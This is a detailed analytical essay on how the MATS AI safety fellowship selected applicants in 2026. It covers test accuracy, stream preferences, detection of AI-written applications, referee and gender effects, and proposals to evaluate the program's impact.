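The test predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.63, almost the same as the composite's 0.62 for these people. The two were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03 between a person's composite grade for research skills and engineering and their score on the nanobots test. Two weak measures that capture different things should predict better together, and *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports a combined AUC of 0.67, although the improvement is small enough to be luck. Adding CodeSignal scores to the composite raised its AUC by only 0.01.

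The test is vulnerable to AI misuse, and this weakness matters more each year. Applicants whom MATS caught misusing AI on the test scored about as high on average as the people who exceeded expectations. Mentors rarely ranked the applicants it caught, but someone who cheated undetected would presumably have looked like one of the best candidates.

If mentors saw the test results before they made their lists, some of the test's apparent accuracy comes from mentors trusting it. Comparing the results with how fellows do in the program would be a better measure of its accuracy.

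### What different streams wanted

The composite applies the same weights to every Empirical stream, but *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* shows that streams in different fields valued different things. It groups 34 of the streams by subject and, for the three largest groups, estimates how each grade affected an applicant's odds, with the other grades held fixed.

Eight interpretability streams strongly favored mathematics. An applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics than average had about three times the odds of being ranked. Relevant research skill roughly doubled the odds. For 13 streams on AI control and oversight, which look for ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems might work against their users, software engineering and soft skills mattered most, and each raised the odds by about 60%. Mathematics made little difference there. (The author's commentary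 says that these streams weighted it strongly negatively, but the coefficient in the table is slightly positive.)

For 11 streams that test AI systems for dangerous abilities, the grades predicted much less, and higher soft skills grades went with lower odds. These mentors probably did not want people who communicate badly. A language model assigned the soft skills grade from the application, so the grade may have reflected polish that these mentors did not care about. The result may also be due to chance, since they ranked only 60 people.

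Mathematics makes up 7% of the composite, so a strong mathematician with modest engineering skills could miss the cutoff and never reach the interpretability mentors who would have wanted them. The author suggests showing streams a separate score for each field, but that would help only applicants who had already made the cutoff. To help the mathematician, MATS would have to use the separate scores for the cutoff itself.

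MATS used different rubrics for its policy tracks, which scored analytical communication instead of technical execution. *10.0 process & design questions* gives AUCs of 0.71 for Policy & Strategy and 0.75 for Technical Governance. The Policy & Strategy figure covers everyone who picked the track, so it is inflated in the same way as the 0.82.

### AI-written applications

Many applicants seem to have ignored the ban on writing with language models, although MATS had warned that breaking it might disqualify them. MATS ran answers through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* found that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer that Pangram rated as almost certainly AI-written. Pangram flagged about half of the answers to the Technical Governance questions and a third or more of those to the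 Empirical ones, but only 7% to 12% of writing samples.

The penalty for answers that looked AI-written was weak. Nearly all applicants had to explain which AI risks they considered most important, and mentors ranked 9.7% of those whose explanation looked human-written and 5.1% of those whose explanation looked AI-written. The AUC based on each applicant's most suspicious answer was 0.57, barely better than chance. Flagged applicants also had slightly lower composite scores, so most of the difference arose before mentors saw the applications.

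This does not show that reviewers penalized AI use. People who have a model write for them may be less capable or less interested in the program. Flagged text was also most common in the governance tracks, where mentors ranked about 7% of applicants, compared with 9% in Empirical, which could explain a little of the gap. Pangram also makes mistakes, and may flag people who write in a second language and use AI only to correct their English. Mentors still ranked about 22 people with a flagged explanation, so MATS evidently did not treat a flag as proof.

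### From Summer 2026 to Winter 2027

MATS ran its first autumn cohort in 2026 and now plans three cohorts a year. For the autumn cohort, it kept the first form to one or two hours and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building. One person accepted into the OpenAI safety team's stream for that cohort writes in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that their résumé showed no machine learning experience.

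The first form was longer for Winter 2027, which had a deadline of 6 September 2026. MATS told applicants to set aside a few hours, or more if they were applying to several tracks. Applicants wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words each and answered up to three questions for each track that had them. They also took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, and named two references, whom MATS would contact only if the application advanced.

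Empirical applicants who passed this stage took one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who did well could apply to streams and rank them. Applicants to the other six tracks chose streams without taking these assessments. Most streams had their own short questions, though some might require a full research proposal. From October, mentors reviewed the applications, often with interviews and further work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS then matched the two sets of rankings to decide on offers.

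The main change is that Empirical applicants now have to demonstrate their ability before they apply to streams. In Summer 2026, a language model produced the decisive score by grading the materials applicants submitted, and only some streams used the research-taste test, which came later. The new order should help people with ability but little relevant experience, whom MATS says it wants. How much it helps depends on whether MATS still gives lower scores for less relevant experience. Its description of the Winter 2027 process does not mention a composite score or say who or what grades the first form.

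The new order also takes more of applicants' time, as a person can now spend a working day on the form and the coding task without ever reaching a mentor. But it gives MATS a sample of work that is much closer to research engineering than a short coding test is. The megastream's task suggests, however, that the people who do well on a longer test may not be the ones the rubric favors.

Matching on both sides' preferences was less of a change, since Summer 2026 applicants had also listed their preferred streams. *Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 people who had accepted a place at the time of its count, 37% went to their first choice and 61% to one of their top three. Excluding the 18 people with no usable preference on record, the figures are 44% and 73%.

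MATS gave no applicant totals for Autumn 2026 or Winter 2027 in its calls or on its application pages. In its general advice to applicants, MATS says it selects about 4–7%, without naming a cohort. A total for Winter 2027 would be hard to compare with the 2,203, because a form that takes several hours and includes a test probably deters some people who would have filled in a short one. Applications for Summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026.

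## Which applicants are favored, and how that could be tested

For Summer 2026, mentors preferred people who already had ties to AI safety. They ranked 8.6% of all applicants, but more than twice that share of those with a referee at an AI safety organization. Mentors may be biased toward these applicants, or the applicants may be better prepared. A group can also be scarce among fellows because few of its members apply. The public data show fairly well who applied and who got in, but give little evidence of why.

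### Prior exposure to AI safety

The rates below come from three reports in the unsigned analysis of May 2026: *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* and *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*

| Group (number of applicants) | Ranked | Comparison group | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee at an AI safety organization (250) | 19.6% | No such referee (1,953) | 7.2% |
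| Academic referee in AI or machine learning (772) | 11.3% | No such referee (1,431) | 7.1% |
| Returning applicants (567) | 15.2% | First-time applicants (1,633) | 6.2% |
| Top fifth on a question about AI risks (423) | 15.1% | Bottom fifth (449) | 3.8% |

Applicants could name two referees. MATS collected references in the second stage, so many people who dropped out early had none. Mentors ranked only 3 of the 412 applicants without a reference. Leaving those 412 out raises the first comparison figure from 7.2% to 8.9%, still less than half of 19.6%. Applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI had the lowest rate, at 4.4%. The author writes that government and policy referees were also associated with lower rates, but the table shows a higher rate for applicants with such a referee (12.2%) than for those without (8.3%).

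Applicants did not need a referee in the field, since 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked did not have one. Mentors could read the references, so they may have responded to a familiar name, to what the referee wrote, or to the work through which the applicant and the referee met. The author concludes that references add little to what MATS already knew about an applicant. However, the model behind that conclusion included only the references, so it can't show whether this is true.

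About a quarter of applicants had applied before. The author attributes most of these returning applicants' advantage to the central stages and writes that the gap "narrows substantially" once applicants reach mentors. The ratio between the two groups' rates does fall, from 2.4 to 1.8, but the difference grows from 9 to 11 percentage points. Among Empirical applicants who applied to streams, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants. The two groups had almost the same average composite score at that point (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors probably saw something in returning applicants that the score didn't measure.

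Some returning applicants may have done better because they had recent research, which the applicant with five offers for Summer 2024 believed they had lacked in earlier rounds. Others may have learned to write a better application or got to know mentors. People who did badly the first time are probably also less likely to try again, which would make returning applicants a stronger group than rejected applicants in general. The form asked only whether a person had applied before, not when they applied or how far they got. The 15.2% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of a rejected applicant's chance next time.

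Applicants also ordered a list of AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference ordering. Mentors ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest fifth of scores, and 5.3%, 8.4%, 10.5% and 15.1% in the successively higher fifths. The AUC was 0.646 in the whole pool and 0.612 among Empirical applicants who applied to streams. The author calls this a substantial drop and infers that most of the effect arose before mentors saw the applications, but the margins of error overlap heavily. In *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the answer to the composite score raised its AUC from 0.68 to 0.71. The gain could be due to chance, but it was larger than the gain from adding CodeSignal.

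By contrast, the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted ranking (AUC 0.525). This count is crude because it gives a serious research program the same weight as a short course. A fault in the form also mixed up the details of courses and research programs, so it is hard to check whether some activities mattered more than others. The length of an applicant's involvement predicted ranking somewhat better (AUC 0.597 among the 1,235 applicants who gave a usable answer).

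### Skill, commitment, connections or agreement

Relevant skill probably explains a good part of these differences. A referee at an AI safety organization has usually seen the applicant do research in the field. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that people who arrive with research experience do much better in the program on average. But skill, at least as MATS graded it, doesn't explain why mentors preferred returning applicants to first-timers with similar scores. Directly relevant experience already raised an applicant's composite score through the relevance multiplier.

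The evidence on commitment is weak. People who have spent longer in the field may care more about it, but they have also had more time to become good at it. The failure of the activity count doesn't show that mentors ignored commitment, since a person can take many courses without being very committed.

Connections are a plausible explanation because some of the organizations that employ safety researchers also supply MATS with mentors. Kidd described a strong reference from an important person as key. A mentor may reasonably trust a colleague whose standards they know, so relying on such references need not be favoritism. MATS could check whether applicants do better with mentors who work with their referees than with other mentors who study the same subject. If they do, their success probably depends partly on who the referee is.

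The question about risks might reward knowledge, because someone who has read the main arguments will know which dangers the field takes most seriously. It might equally reward agreement, since someone who knows the arguments well but rejects them could score as badly as someone who has never heard them. An applicant could also learn the expected order in an afternoon, which is the sort of imitation Habryka worried about in the dispute over quality. The score will become less useful if many applicants do this.

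If mentors had accepted weaker applicants because of their connections, those applicants should do worse as fellows. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* shows no sign of this in the Winter 2026 cohort. The 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization had an average mentor rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54, a difference that could be due to chance. However, a mentor who was impressed by a reference during selection may still have been impressed by it when rating the fellow.

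The same reasoning would suggest that mentors set too low a bar for people with academic referees in AI or machine learning, who averaged 7.18 against 7.67 for everyone else. But the report compares seven types of referee among 86 people, so one gap of that size is not very surprising.

Even a process that judges skill correctly can favor people who had an early start. Kidd advised applicants to consider other programs, such as SPAR, ARENA and LASR Labs, partly because they strengthen a résumé. Participants can also meet potential referees there. Someone who narrowly misses a place in one program then has less to show when applying to the next, so a small difference in early access can grow into a large one. Kidd also said that selection doesn't currently emphasize broad knowledge of AI safety, mostly because mentors don't necessarily want it, and he thought this might be a weakness.

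### Education and age

Formal credentials seem to matter less than experience in the field. Kidd said the median age of fellows was 27, the youngest was 18, and the oldest in a recent cohort was 55 or 60. About 20% had no bachelor's degree, mostly because they were still undergraduates, and about 15% already had a PhD. MATS (2026) told Summer 2026 applicants that machine learning experience was helpful but not required, and that many successful fellows had come from fields such as mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies.

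For applicants, the best figures are in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2026 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| Summer 2026 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

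The doctoral share of applicants rose in every cohort until Winter 2026. The author concludes that applicants are becoming less formally credentialed, based only on the 8% doctoral share reported for Summer 2026. That figure is doubtful because a quarter of the applicants are missing from that row. If all of them were at the doctoral level, the true share would be about a third.

The two sets of figures don't show whether MATS disfavors people with doctorates, because they probably count degrees differently, with the table including degrees that people are still working toward and Kidd counting only finished ones. Compared directly, the figures would put people with doctorates at 28% of applicants in Winter 2026 but only about 15% of fellows. They would also put people without a degree at 2% of applicants and 20% of fellows, which is hard to believe. Neither source gives admission rates by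 education or age, so Nanda's case for judging work over credentials remains untested for the program as a whole.

### Gender

MATS has better data on gender. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports the share of applicants who met mentors' standards, with 95% confidence intervals. For the first two cohorts, the author had to approximate who met those standards.

| Cohort | Men who passed | Women who passed | Women as a share of applicants of known gender |
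|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 8.2% (5.9–11.4%) | 11.1% (6.7–17.8%) | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.0% (5.2–9.4%) | 5.3% (3.0–9.0%) | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | 9.3% (7.0–12.2%) | 10.2% (6.8–15.2%) | 29% |
| Summer 2026 | 8.3% (6.7–10.2%) | 7.0% (4.9–9.8%) | 31% |

Women did slightly better than men in the two winter cohorts and slightly worse in the two summer ones. Over all four, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. Given these numbers, the true rate for women could be anywhere from about 2.5 percentage points lower than men's to about 1.5 points higher. Summer 2026 was the first cohort with fully central and partly blinded review, but the change made no clear difference to either rate.

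So the shortage of women among fellows comes mostly from who applies. Women's share of applicants had grown in every cohort but was still less than a third in Summer 2026. The analysis has a gender for only 1,373 of the Summer 2026 applicants, so these figures leave out many people. Equal pass rates don't guarantee equal treatment. If women apply only when they are very well qualified, they should pass more often than men, and equal rates would then be a sign of bias. The data on race are too incomplete to support a conclusion.

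Pass rates also leave out people who decided the program had no place for them and never applied. In the November 2025 LessWrong discussion, a self-described atypical applicant reported having no PhD, technical skills or background in AI, and no longer being early in their career. They wanted a mentor who would let them think and write about intelligence until they had a thesis worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want people to test specific hypotheses, and the person was unsure about applying. At least one mentor in the same discussion had recently looked for fellows who would be happy to spend the whole period thinking, so such places existed, but they were rare and evidently hard to find.

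### Location

According to MATS's announcement for Summer 2026, people of any nationality can take part, and roughly half of fellows are international. Where they work depends on their mentor's preference, and some work remotely. Free travel and housing remove much of the cost of attending from far away. The announcement does not mention help with visas, which could matter as much as money. Kidd said MATS does not employ its fellows, who receive grants from a third party. They therefore presumably have no employer to sponsor a work visa.

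Knowing that half of fellows are international reveals little about selection without knowing what share of applicants are. International applicants would be getting in at less than half the rate of everyone else if they made up 70% of applicants, but at more than twice the rate if they made up 30%. It is also unclear whom MATS counts as international, since the program has sites in two countries. No admission rates by country have been published, so nobody outside MATS can measure bias by location.

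### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety. This could be because the program trains people well or because it picks people who would have entered the field anyway. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) looked at how 17 programs try to separate these explanations. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants. She considered MATS one of the most transparent, but its evidence came from a survey that 46% of alumni had answered. In that survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and she argued that people this motivated were the most likely to have entered the field without help.

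Her proposal uses a method called regression discontinuity. A program scores its applicants and admits those above a cutoff. Someone just above it is probably no better than someone just below, so the main difference between the two is that only one of them attended. An evaluator chooses an outcome, such as working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and measures how much it jumps at the cutoff:

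effect of admission = average outcome just above the cutoff − average outcome just below it

Suppose 60% of people just above the cutoff have such a job after 18 months, and 45% of those just below. Admission would then have raised the chance of having one by 15 percentage points for people near the cutoff, even if nearly all the top scorers found jobs.

Thomas-Walters cited one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers to show how imprecise judgments of talent are. The average score barely changed between the first rating and a later one, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers below average.

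The study could combine application scores that programs already hold with outcomes from LinkedIn and conference proceedings. Programs would need applicants' consent or a documented legal justification, because they collected the scores for another purpose. Thomas-Walters acknowledged that most cohorts are too small to study alone and suggested pooling cohorts from several programs.

A further difficulty is that MATS's composite score decides only who reaches mentors, not who gets in. If scoring above the cutoff raised an applicant's chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, a 15-point effect of admission would appear as a difference of only 1.5 points at the cutoff. Detecting that difference would take thousands of applicants on each side.

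The waiting list might work better, because mentors wanted everyone on it and whether a place opens up depends partly on who happens to decline. But the Summer 2026 list had only 63 people, and comparing them with the 63 weakest applicants who got offers would leave a margin of error of about 17 points, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts. Many people on the list probably join other programs, so the comparison would show how much better MATS is than their next option.

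A commenter with experience in global health preferred an experiment in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants for one round, but admitted that this would be harsh on those who lost. Another commenter thought a lottery would be fair if MATS announced it in advance, because the ranking of the best applicants is mostly noise. The losers could receive a certificate saying they had reached the final group. A lottery would give cleaner evidence than a cutoff, since the two groups would differ only by chance.

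Kidd objected that mentors choose the fellows and MATS can't make them take people they don't want. Mentors are volunteers, and he regards them as the program's main clients. He also expected artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thought even one cohort of slightly weaker fellows could do real harm by wasting the best mentors' time. He said the most valuable results, such as new organizations and field-defining research, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the program. He added that the program mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. He also said that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had evaluated MATS in detail but had not published the evaluations.

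These objections are strong against a lottery but weak against the original proposal. Thomas-Walters replied that a study of past applicants would not make any cohort worse or require any mentor to take an unwanted fellow. It would also avoid most of the wait, because people who applied for Summer 2024 have already had more than two years to find jobs and publish. She pointed out that an evaluator could also measure speed by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field. The commenter who wanted the lottery worried that a program could run such a study privately and publish only a favorable result. Another commenter suggested publishing the plan first and having someone record the outcomes without knowing who had been admitted.

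Several people doubted that applicants near the cutoff were the right ones to study. If a few exceptional fellows account for most of a program's impact, studying the weakest person admitted reveals little about its value. Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so the program may make the most difference to applicants near the cutoff. That is plausible for getting a job but less convincing for founding an organization, where meeting the right collaborator could matter a great deal even to someone who could easily have found a job.

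A study of the cutoff or a lottery would measure what admission does for people near the cutoff, not whether selection is fair. If mentors gave everyone with a famous referee an undeserved advantage, the study could still correctly find that MATS helps the people it barely admits, without detecting the applicants who lost places to that advantage. To test for the advantage directly, MATS could show mentors the full text of every reference but hide the referee's name and employer on a random half of applications, then check whether this narrows the gap in ranking rates between applicants with famous referees and other applicants. Mentors would lose some information they probably value, but they would still choose their own fellows.
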